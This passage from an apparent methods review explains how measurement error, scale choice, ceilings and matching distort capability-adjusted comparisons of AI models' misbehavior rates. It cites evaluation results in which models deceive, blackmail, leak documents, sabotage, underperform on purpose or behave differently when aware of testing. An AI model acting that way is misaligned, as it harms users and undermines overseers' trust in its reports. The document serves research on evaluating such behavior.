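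A larger study of open models found that knowledge exams favor large models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks and separated the ability common to all six from the abilities specific to each. General ability rose strongly with model size. So did the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even after adjusting for general ability. Large models therefore do better on such an exam than their general ability would predict, and a researcher who uses it as the control will overestimate how capable they are compared with small ones. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly depended on size but depended heavily on how developers had tuned the model. Safety training is also a form of tuning, so a control that includes instruction-following may remove some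 of the effect the researcher is looking for.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by general ability alone. This ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent was also in the top 1 percent by general ability. Errors in capability scores may therefore matter most among the strongest models, which safety researchers most want to compare.

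Kearns sees a different problem in scores of this type. Model size predicts benchmark results so well that the main factor extracted from them is often just a proxy for size. Ren and colleagues' capability score fits this description, since it closely tracked training computation. A researcher who adjusts for such a score learns how models of similar scale compare, which is a narrower question than the one they meant to answer.

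### A scale with no natural unit

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Exam scores don't have one, because going from 85 to 90 percent may take a much bigger or smaller improvement than going from 50 to 55. Ratings based on wins and losses have a real unit, but it measures the odds of beating a rival, and a model that almost always writes better code than another isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

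The spacing between models in the Epoch index comes from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. This curve treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50 to 73 percent. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the benchmark data about equally well and would space the models somewhat differently. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. Lewis replies that the data establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

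Unequal steps in the index do little harm to rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores, but they can distort regression residuals, which depend on the distances between scores. The invented models J, K, L and M had index values of 130, 140, 150 and 160, and L came out best after adjustment, with J second. Suppose that their true capabilities, on a scale with equal steps, are 130, 133, 136 and 160. The order is unchanged, but J now comes out best, with a residual of −1.1 against −0.9 for L, and K drops from third to last. This distortion is much larger than a different choice of curve would cause. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve affects only fine detail, and that replacing the index with a simple ranking gives almost the same results (a correlation of about 0.97). The larger risk is that benchmark performance as a whole may misrepresent the abilities people care about,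 which no choice of curve can fix.

Lewis also suspects that what the index measures has changed over time. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the newer models. If so, adjusting for the index in a panel that mixes models from 2023 and 2026 controls for somewhat different skills in the older models than in the newer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this change far from conclusive.

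### The gap that a noisy control leaves

Even a control that measures the right thing contains random error. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance, so the same exam is much less reliable for comparing similar models. On the 198 GPQA questions that Wang and colleagues used, a model that gets about half right has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance accounts for about 6 percent of the variance and the reliability is 0.94. If the standard deviation is 5 points, chance accounts for about half the variance and the reliability is about 0.5.

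The size of the resulting bias is easy to derive. Suppose there are two groups of models, perhaps from two developers, and the models in group 2 are on average D units more capable than those in group 1. In both groups, misbehavior rises by B percentage points per unit of true capability, and nothing else affects it. Equally capable models therefore misbehave at the same rate, and a correct adjustment would find no gap between the groups. But the researcher sees only a score, which is true capability plus random noise. Let R be the score's reliability within each group.

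Without adjustment, the gap between the groups is B × D. The regression then estimates how much misbehavior rises per point of score within the groups:

slope = B × (variance of true capability) ÷ (variance of true capability + variance of noise) = B × R.

The slope is too shallow because the noise spreads the scores out without changing the misbehavior rates. The groups' average scores still differ by about D, since random noise averages out. The adjustment therefore subtracts B × R × D, which leaves

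false gap = B × D − B × R × D = B × D × (1 − R).

If misbehavior rises by 10 points per unit of capability, the groups differ by 1 unit, and the capability scores have a reliability of 0.8, then the unadjusted gap is 10 points. Adjustment removes only 8 of them, so the researcher wrongly reports that group 2 misbehaves 2 points more often at equal capability. With a reliability of 0.5, the false gap would be 5 points. If capability lowered misbehavior instead, the more capable group would wrongly look safer at equal capability.

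Comparing two models with the same score also shows where the 2 points come from. Suppose group 1 averages 0 and group 2 averages 1, and take a model from each with a score of 0.5. The model from group 1 scored above its group's average, probably in part by luck, so the best estimate of its true capability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model from group 2 scored below its group's average, probably in part by bad luck, so the best estimate for it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The two models therefore probably differ by 0.2 units of true capability, which accounts for the 2 points of misbehavior.

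*Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* (Eriksson and Häggström, 2014) confirmed this by simulating children who took an arithmetic test twice. Each child had some trait that was related to arithmetic ability with a strength of 0.4. Half the variance in scores among children with the same level of the trait was noise, and no child's ability changed between the tests. Adjusting for the first test still made the trait appear to improve results on the second. This false effect averaged 0.2, as the formula predicts, and was above zero in more than 98 percent of 1,000 simulated datasets.

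The formula requires the reliability within groups, which is lower than the reliability across the whole panel when the groups differ in capability. If two equally large groups are two within-group standard deviations apart, a reliability of 0.9 for the whole panel corresponds to only 0.8 within each group. A researcher who used 0.9 would underestimate the false gap by half.

### Why more models make it worse

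Adding models, the usual remedy for low statistical power, shrinks only the random uncertainty around the adjusted gap. It does not shrink the false gap, because B × D × (1 − R) does not depend on the number of models. If the standard error of the adjusted gap is 2 points with 20 models, it will be about 1 point with 80 models and 0.5 points with 320. The false gap of 2 points is then one standard error from zero with 20 models, which is weak evidence of a difference, and four standard errors from zero with 320, which looks like very strong evidence.

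Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false association in 92 percent of the runs. They showed that the false-positive rate approaches 100 percent as samples grow, and that it is usually highest when reliability is moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.7. When reliability is very low, a study has too little statistical power to detect any association, real or false.

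Errors in capability scores can also make two safety tests appear to agree for reasons other than capability. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else. Their correlation with each other is 0.64, and perfect adjustment for capability would reduce it to zero. Adjusting with a capability score whose reliability is 0.8 leaves a correlation of 0.26. This would be hard to distinguish from noise in a panel of 20 models, but in a panel of 200 it would look like solid evidence that the tests measure a common disposition.

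### Errors that favor one group

The formula assumes random errors that are equally common in both groups. Contamination violates this assumption. A contaminated model has seen benchmark questions during training and can answer them from memory, which inflates its score. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the capability gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is.

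Suppose two groups of models are equally capable and misbehave at the same rate, but one group's capability scores are half a unit too high. With the numbers above, the regression has a slope of 8 points per unit, so it predicts 4 more points of misbehavior for the inflated group. Because that group's actual rate is no higher, the adjustment makes it look 4 points safer. A developer could therefore improve its adjusted safety result by training on the exam.

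The error reverses when greater capability goes with better behavior, as in Petrova and Burden's panel, where the closed models behaved better than the open-weight ones. If the index overstates what the open-weight models can do, adjusting for it would predict better behavior than their true capability warrants and make their conduct look worse than it is. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) lists as a mistake the belief that errors in a control variable can only weaken an association. When the errors are related to other variables in the analysis, nobody can predict the direction of the bias without knowing how they are related.

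A control that measures the wrong skill can distort the comparison even more. Suppose that two developers' models do equally well on knowledge exams, but one developer's models are a unit better at agentic tasks, and each unit of agentic skill adds 10 points of misbehavior. Adjusting for exam scores removes none of this gap, so the full 10 points look like a difference in disposition. Adding exam questions won't help, because the exam already measures knowledge accurately. In Wang and colleagues' panel, the exam average correlated at 0.60 with success at agentic customer-service tasks, so it accounted for only about a third of the variance in the models' ranks on those tasks.

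### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the measures' reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root therefore gives an estimate of the true one. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example in the other direction. If a predictor's true correlation with an outcome is 0.5, and the predictor's reliability is 0.8, a researcher will observe about 0.45.

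Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the Epoch index and their general alignment factor. If the index had a reliability of 0.90 and the factor 0.85, which are assumed values, the corrected correlation would be

0.72 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.85) = 0.72 ÷ 0.875 = 0.82.

After the correction, capability and measured alignment would share 68 percent of their variance (0.82²), up from 52 percent (0.72²).

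The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 19 models, the interval around 0.72 ran from about 0.40 to 0.89. Dividing both ends by 0.875 gives a range of 0.46 to 1.02, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. The result is also sensitive to the assumed reliabilities. If both were 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 1.03, so either the measures are more reliable than that, or chance or shared errors inflated the original 0.72. Tests that use similar scoring may well share errors.

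### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to control for the skill that the safety test requires. Lewis recommends replacing questions about general capability with specific ones wherever possible. For a test in which agents might leak documents, the control would be success at similar office tasks instead of an exam average. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which could be used as controls for tests in those fields. Statistical models with several ability axes estimate more than one skill at once.

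Random error shrinks when researchers average several tests. If one test has reliability R, the average of k equally good tests with independent errors has a reliability of

k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R).

Averaging three tests that each have a reliability of 0.7 gives a score with a reliability of 0.875, which would shrink the false gap in the example from 3 points to 1.25. But averaging three knowledge exams doesn't reduce the error from leaving out agentic skill, because none of them measures it.

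With several tests, researchers can also estimate reliability from how well the tests agree and build it into the analysis. Westfall and Yarkoni did this with data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. Some traits, such as extraversion, are supposed to be the same in both questionnaires. Ordinary regression often indicated that each version of such a trait contributed separately to people's behavior. After accounting for unreliability, they found almost no separate contributions for those traits.

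Researchers with only one capability score can enter its reliability into an errors-in-variables model, which then corrects the slope. In the example above, the model would divide the slope of 8 by 0.8 to get the true slope of 10, and the false gap would disappear. Lord (1958), in *Large-Sample Covariance Analysis When the Control Variable Is Fallible*, presented a correction of this type for comparisons between groups. Culpepper and Aguinis (2011), in *Using analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) with fallible covariates*, compared several methods and found that errors-in-variables models did best on accuracy, power and false positives. But Counsell and Cribbie (2017) found that the estimates are biased if the researcher enters the wrong reliability. In the example, entering 0.9 would leave a false gap of 1.1 points, and entering 0.6 would overcorrect and make the more capable group look 3.3 points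 safer than the other.

Properly correcting for errors in capability scores also takes far more data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a case in which the control was strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome, and the true adjusted correlation was 0.3. A researcher would need about 80 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation with a perfect control. The number rose to about 180 when the control had a reliability of 0.8, and to about 1,200 when it had a reliability of 0.4. Panels of AI models seldom include more than a few dozen models, so a corrected analysis will often miss a real difference in disposition.

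A sensitivity analysis needs no extra models. The researcher repeats the adjustment with a range of assumed reliabilities and reports where the conclusion changes. Westfall and Yarkoni used this method to test whether two measures of agreeableness each helped predict illegal drug use. Both did so only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the analysis didn't support the finding that both helped.

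For a gap between two groups of models, the critical reliability is the share of the unadjusted gap that the adjustment removed. In the example, adjustment removed 8 of 10 points, so random error could explain the remaining 2 if the reliability within groups were 0.8. If adjustment had removed only 3 points, random error could explain the other 7 only if the reliability were as low as 0.3. An average of several long exams is unlikely to be that unreliable unless the models in each group are very similar in capability.

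## Rates near zero or one hundred percent and curved relationships

Even with a perfectly measured capability score, the adjustment will be wrong if the researcher assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between capability and misbehavior. The regressions so far have used straight lines, but a misbehavior rate can't keep following a sloped line as capability increases, because it can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

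### The logistic curve

The usual replacement is the logistic curve, the stretched S that Epoch AI also uses for benchmark scores. If p is the misbehavior rate, the odds of misbehavior are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × capability.

Adding one unit of log-odds always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but the effect on the rate depends heavily on where the model starts.

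| Step in log-odds | Rate before | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| −2 to −1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 to 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

Two developers' models can therefore have the same slope b but very different gaps in misbehavior rate between the weaker and stronger model. If one developer's weaker model misbehaves in 0.7 percent of runs and another's in 50 percent, the same improvement in capability adds about 1 percentage point to the first developer's rate and 23 to the second's.

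The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve may hardly matter in the middle of a panel's capability range. For the five invented models A to E, with 100 runs each, a logistic regression gives expected rates within 0.6 percentage points of the straight line, and A and B still almost tie after adjustment. The two methods disagree outside the range of the data. For a model with a capability score of 10, the line predicts a rate of −1.2 percent and the logistic curve predicts 1.8 percent. For a model scoring 100, the line predicts 17 percent and the logistic curve predicts 26 percent. The five models score between 30 and 70, so their data can't show which prediction is closer.

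### Whose models change more depends on the scale

Whether capability matters more for one developer's models than for another's can depend on the scale used to compare rates. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents deceive in long office tasks that give them a reason to. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the stronger model deceived less often than the weaker one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
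|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Claude Haiku 4.5: 97.1% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 84.7% |
| Stronger model | Claude Opus 5: 83.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.8% |
| Drop in percentage points | 13.8 | 36.9 |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Growth in runs without deception | 5.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

Three arithmetically correct comparisons of the same results give different answers. In percentage points, the difference between OpenAI's models is almost three times as large as the difference between Anthropic's. In log-odds, Anthropic's difference is larger by 0.1, but if long tasks make up about a third of the benchmark's 1,532 tasks, that is well within chance and the two developers tie. Counting the runs without deception puts Anthropic clearly ahead.

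The same problem arises in psychology research on repetition, which makes people more likely to believe a statement. The effect looks largest for statements that people are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalyzed two experiments with a probit model, which is like a logistic model but uses the bell curve. They found that this pattern could appear even if repetition shifted every statement by the same amount on the model's underlying scale. With settings from an earlier simulation they discuss, repetition raises belief from 50 to 79 percent for an uncertain statement, from 2 to 12 percent for an implausible one, and from 97.7 to 99.7 percent for one that nearly everybody already believes.

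Such artifacts are common in large datasets. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for genetic effects that differ between men and women. Genes appeared to affect height differently in the two sexes, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, but the difference vanished when they analyzed the logarithm of height. A variant that makes everyone 1 percent taller adds more centimeters to men because men are taller on average. Of 188 significant sex differences in genetic effects across 32 traits, 23 percent disappeared on the log scale and 46 percent disappeared on at least one of the scales they tried.

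When an effect changes direction, no rescaling that keeps the models in order can remove the change. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, the rank correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.71 among Anthropic's models and −0.90 among Alibaba's Qwen models. This contrast doesn't depend on the scale, but it is based on five models from each developer.

The choice of scale should depend on the question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, notes that public health researchers generally agree on comparing absolute rates, while a multiplicative scale can suit the study of mechanisms. By the same reasoning, a company choosing a model should compare percentage points, because those determine how many incidents it will see. A researcher studying how capability affects a disposition has better reason to use log-odds, but should check whether the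 conclusion also holds in percentage points.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides each increase in misbehavior by the gap between the starting rate and 100 percent. One of its starting models, Gemma-4-31B, already deceived in about 70 percent of cases. A rise of 15 percentage points would count as about 0.5 for that model and 0.15 for a model that started at zero.

### What zero in 100 runs means

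A model that doesn't misbehave in any of 100 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 3 percent. A model with that rate would show no misbehavior in about 5 percent of such tests (0.97¹⁰⁰), and a model with a true rate of 1 percent would show none in about 37 percent.

Medical researchers use the rule of three, which says that if an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment lacks the effect. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a model never misbehaves in 500 runs, 100 in each of five scenarios, the upper limit for its misbehavior rate is 0.6 percent overall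 but 3 percent in each scenario.

A zero rate is also weak evidence that one model is better than another. If model F misbehaves in 0 of 100 runs and model G in 3 of 100, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. G would have to misbehave in at least six runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The ratio of the two rates doesn't help, because it is either zero or infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that researchers often wrongly conclude from such a ratio that the sample was too small to be informative, when zero events in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference.

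The rarer the misbehavior, the less a clean record shows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean record should shift belief between a riskier model and one with half its harm rate. The odds of the riskier model are multiplied by

((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))ⁿ.

If a model gives no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, and true rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.07 and its probability falls from 50 to about 7 percent. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 percent. At the first pair of rates, even one harmful output in 520 favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1 percent rate would produce about five on average.

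These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is often untrue of safety tests. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models give out dangerous biomedical information, has 480 prompts, consisting of 20 versions each of 24 scenarios. Its statistical analysis therefore uses 24 scenario averages instead of 480 separate results. In the extreme case where a model always responds the same way to all 20 versions, zero disclosures in 480 prompts is equivalent to zero in 24, and the upper limit is about 12 percent instead of the 0.6 percent for 480 independent prompts.

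### Logistic, beta-binomial and rank-based analyses

Logistic regression uses the counts directly, so it can include models with a rate of zero, whose log-odds would be minus infinity. It assumes the log-odds change linearly with capability. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from training data, tested this assumption for its four predictors and rejected it for three. It still used straight lines because more flexible curves did worse on held-out stronger models.

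Logistic regression also fails if one developer's models never misbehave, because the best-fitting baseline for that developer is minus infinity. The software typically reports a huge coefficient with an interval too wide to be useful.

A more common problem is pseudoreplication. Plain logistic regression treats 500 runs from each of twenty models as 10,000 independent observations, even though models of equal capability differ in disposition.

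A beta-binomial model allows for this by letting each model's true rate vary around the rate that its capability predicts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses such a model for repeated answers from one language model. The probability of d events in R runs is

C(R, d) × Be(d + μφ, R − d + (1 − μ)φ) ÷ Be(μφ, (1 − μ)φ),

where C(R, d) is the number of ways to choose d runs out of R, Be is the beta function, μ is the average rate and φ is the precision. A low φ means that true rates vary widely. As φ grows, the result approaches the ordinary binomial model, in which every run has the same chance.

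Suppose the average rate is 10 percent, φ is 19 and each model has 100 runs. The standard deviation of the observed rates is then 7.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 under the binomial model. About 3 percent of models would show no misbehavior in any run, compared with 0.003 percent under the binomial model.

Ignoring this variation can badly distort the results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared the binomial and beta-binomial models on repeated judgments by language models, which tend to repeat the same mistakes. On one dataset, the binomial intervals were about one-twelfth as wide as the beta-binomial ones. Across both datasets, the binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and the beta-binomial model did so in 26. Even the beta-binomial intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers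 in only 57 percent of settings on the harder dataset. In a comparison of AI models, the beta-binomial model would also need separate terms for developers, because it treats the variation in each AI model's rate as independent of the others. φ is also hard to estimate from a small panel.

Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, so they are the same for percentage points and log-odds. But they give too much weight to tiny differences near 0 or 100 percent. In Xu and colleagues' long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 99.64 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 99.45 percent, a difference of perhaps one task. Both this difference and the 31-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 count as one rank. Ranks are also coarse when there are few models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that among eight models, swapping two neighbors lowers a perfect correlation to 0.976.

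### Tests that most models pass or fail

None of these methods can recover information that a test did not collect. Wang and colleagues first measured resistance to jailbreaks with a single template, a role-play prompt wrapped around each forbidden request. Eleven of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank them against one another. The researchers then added a template with an instruction not to refuse and another that specifies the beginning of the model's answer, and averaged the results of all three. No model had a perfect average score, and the correlation with AgentHarm after adjusting for capability rose from +0.50 to +0.72.

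Removing the ceiling probably explains only part of the increase. The correlation was +0.70 for the template against refusals, +0.62 for the one that dictates the beginning of the response, and +0.44 for the role-play template when the team scored it as part of the set of three. The average of the three gave a correlation only slightly higher than the best single template did, and another set of templates might have given a different result. With 19 models, part of the increase could also be chance.

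XSTest, which Wang and colleagues used to check for excessive refusal, had a similar problem. Every model refused between 83 and 100 percent of the test's openly harmful prompts. A weak correlation with rates in such a narrow range is poor evidence that two dispositions are unrelated.

In Xu and colleagues' long tasks, five of the nine models deceived in at least 94 percent of runs, and the team acknowledges that these rates make it hard to tell models apart by capability. A flat trend among those five would be little evidence about whether capability affects deception. Weaker temptations, which some models resist and others don't, would be more informative.

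Average scores for several behaviors in Petrova and Burden's study are near the top of the five-point scale: 4.83 for not underperforming on purpose, 4.83 for behaving properly when aware of a test, and 4.65 for refusing harmful content. The 24 models' scores for behavior when aware of a test ranged only from 4.40 to 5.00, while their scores for protecting private data ranged from 1.22 to 5.00. Every model got the same score on 27 scenarios, which Petrova and Burden dropped from their factor analysis.

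These ceilings affect how to interpret Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor. Strategic deception had a weight of 0.96 on it, while deliberate underperformance had 0.23 and behavior when a model is aware of being tested had 0.37. The last two may be separate from the rest of alignment. But when models hardly differ on a behavior, its scores are less reliable, so it would have a low weight even if it were part of the same disposition. Petrova and Burden say that either current models handle these behaviors well or the scenarios need to be harder.

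### Relationships that change direction

Logistic curves and rank correlations both assume that misbehavior moves in one direction as capability increases. Suppose five models with capability scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 misbehave in 4, 10, 14, 10 and 4 percent of runs. The best straight line is flat and the rank correlation is zero, so adjusting for capability with either one changes nothing, even though capability could explain every difference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model propensities with a curve that can rise and then fall. It is the product of a rising logistic curve and a falling one, and it becomes an ordinary logistic curve if either the rise or the fall is moved infinitely far out.

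*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) claims that the relationship between capability and truthfulness reverses between smaller and larger models. It compares scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid popular falsehoods. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.989, so models that did better on HellaSwag did worse on TruthfulQA. Across larger models from several other families, the correlation was above +0.78. Ren and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between TruthfulQA and capability in their chat models, most of which were larger than the small Pythia models. Amin cites earlier work in which truthfulness first fell and then recovered as models grew.

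Eight models are enough to show that the two scores moved in opposite directions within Pythia. If the models were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from −0.998 to −0.94. Amin also shuffled the scores at random to see how often chance produces so strong a correlation, and got a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is about as low as possible with the 40,320 orderings of eight models. But the models share a recipe and differ mainly in size, and any two quantities that change steadily with size will have a correlation close to +1 or −1, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The result therefore describes one recipe and doesn't show that better reasoning makes a model less truthful.

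The evidence for where the reversal happens is weaker. Amin estimates that it occurs at about 3.5 billion parameters in Pythia, but the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, past the size of the largest Pythia model. The correlation of −0.989 also includes the two models above 3.5 billion parameters, so any recovery within the family would have to be small.

Most of the support for a reversal comes from comparing families, which differ in more than size. Amin's estimates of the turning point range from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, show no decline at any size tested. Amin also reports that, among models already found to show truthfulness rising with HellaSwag scores, subtracting each family's average strengthens the correlation between the two from +0.71 to +0.82. Grouping the models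 this way partly guarantees a positive correlation.

Adjusting scores by division can reverse the sign of a correlation. When Amin divided both scores by the width of the model (the length of the lists of numbers it uses internally), Pythia's correlation changed from −0.989 to +0.963. Arithmetic alone can produce such a change. If one score rises from 30 to 60 and another falls from 40 to 30 while the width grows tenfold, the divided scores fall from 30 to 6 and from 40 to 3. Both now fall because they share a growing denominator. Amin acknowledges that such division can create a spurious positive correlation and relies on a separate experiment with the models' output layers to support the explanation based on width.

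A researcher who suspects a reversal can add a squared capability term to the regression or fit the weaker and stronger models separately. Both methods need more models than most panels contain. Splitting a panel of eight leaves four models in each half, and four models will fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24, so even that result would barely reach significance in either half.

### Models that cannot perform the act

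A model can also have a rate of zero because it lacks the skill to misbehave. Suppose an act of sabotage takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and three models each attempt it in 20 percent of runs.

| Chance of completing each step | Attempts that succeed | Measured misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 12.0% |

The measured rate rises about 600-fold while the inclination to attempt sabotage stays the same. The weakest model would almost certainly show no successful sabotage in 100 runs. The rule of three would then correctly limit its rate of successful sabotage to about 3 percent, but that limit does not apply to how often it tries.

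Counting attempts as misbehavior would reveal the constant 20 percent if testers can recognize failed attempts. Testers could also instruct each model to carry out the same act and exclude those that can't, but the result would then apply only to models with enough skill.

A third option, called a hurdle model, analyzes the data in two parts. The first estimates the chance that an AI model with a given capability ever misbehaves, and the second estimates how often it misbehaves if it does so at all. The two parts can have different slopes, so capability can determine whether a model is able to misbehave without affecting how often an able model does. But a model that could misbehave but didn't and a model that couldn't both score zero, so the researcher still needs a separate test of ability to interpret the first part.

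## Matched comparisons within model families and across developers

Matching means comparing only models that are about equally capable. The researcher then doesn't have to estimate how misbehavior changes with capability, or choose whether to model that relationship as a straight line or a curve.

### How matching works

The researcher first chooses a capability score and a caliper, which is the largest difference in scores allowed between two matched models. The researcher then drops every model that scores outside the range both groups cover, pairs each remaining model with the model in the other group that has the closest score, and averages the differences in misbehavior across the pairs.

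Suppose developers V and W each have four models:

| V's models | Capability | Misbehavior rate | W's models | Capability | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40 | 6% | W1 | 58 | 15% |
| V2 | 50 | 8% | W2 | 69 | 18% |
| V3 | 60 | 9% | W3 | 80 | 22% |
| V4 | 70 | 13% | W4 | 90 | 30% |

V's models misbehave in 9 percent of runs on average and W's in about 21 percent. The two developers' capability scores overlap only between 58 and 70, where each has two models. With a caliper of 3 points, V3 pairs with W1 and V4 with W2. W1 misbehaves 6 percentage points more often than V3, and W2 misbehaves 5 points more often than V4, so the matched gap is 5.5 points, less than half the unmatched gap of 12. Like regression, matching leaves out any effect that W's training has on misbehavior through capability.

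Models matched on capability can misbehave at very different rates. Three models scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the panel's average on Wang and colleagues' combined exam measure, but OpenAI's o3-mini blackmailed or leaked in 1 percent of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 30 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 81 percent.

Matching models on a score controls for capability only as well as the score measures it. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed their assigned logging task about equally often (93.9 and 93.0 percent of runs). GPT-5-mini took a misaligned action in 0.3 percent of its 640 runs and Gemini in 27.5 percent. But the logging task is too easy to be a good measure of capability, since Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, completed it in 98.9 percent of runs.

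### What matching costs

Matching discards data. V and W lost half their models, and a caliper of 1 point would leave a single pair. Real panels are often no better. Wang and colleagues' larger panel had 41 models, but only six of its 12 developers contributed four or more models.

Noise in the capability score limits how narrow a useful caliper can be. In that panel, a typical model's standard error was 1.6 points on MMLU and 3.3 on GPQA, while the standard deviations across models were 8.7 and 18.2. Two equally capable models would typically differ by about 0.18 on the combined measure by chance. A caliper much narrower than that would exclude many pairs of equally capable models.

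Matching also can't compare models that have no counterpart. W3 and W4 are more capable than any of V's models, so the 5.5-point gap describes only V's strongest models and W's weakest. This problem is common at the frontier, where one developer is often ahead and the models people most want to compare have no counterpart. A regression would produce an estimate for W4, but only by extending V's line 20 points beyond V's best model.

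Noise in the capability scores can also make the remaining pairs unfair, because a model's true capability is probably closer to its own developer's average than its score is. If the score has a reliability of 0.8 within each developer, the best estimates are 67 for V4 and 70 for W2, even though V4 scored a point higher. The estimates for V3 and W1 are 59 and 61. W's model is therefore probably more capable in both pairs. If each point of capability adds 0.2 points of misbehavior, about half a point of the 5.5-point gap comes from this difference in capability. A narrower caliper would not help, because it relies on the same noisy scores. A second capability test could reveal the problem, since W's models would tend to beat their partners on it.

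### What a size ladder holds fixed

Researchers can avoid comparing developers by using a size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in size. The models usually come out at about the same time, and the developer trains them on similar data with similar methods and the same rules about what to refuse. A ladder therefore controls for release date and developer without researchers having to measure either.

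Comparing models of different sizes within a family may not control for everything that happens after the initial training on text. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs (distillation). The small model may then copy the large one's refusals and habits without its skill, which would make misbehavior appear to vary less with size than if the developer had trained each model separately. A developer may also give its flagship more reinforcement learning or safety training than the small models. Any trend across the family then combines the effects of size and extra training, which outsiders can seldom separate.

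Additional training can change the way a model misbehaves. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with the standard versions from the same families. The reasoning versions used strategic deception much less often, but their rate of direct misbehavior rose to around 80 percent. A researcher who assumed the two versions differed only in capability would attribute the change to capability, when it may come from the reasoning training.

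### Flat within each family, rising across families

A trend across a whole panel can be absent from every family in it, as in the earlier example of developers X and Y. Suppose that two families, Alder and Birch, have three models each:

| Family | Capability scores | Misbehavior rate of every model |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30, 40, 50 | 5% |
| Birch | 60, 70, 80 | 15% |

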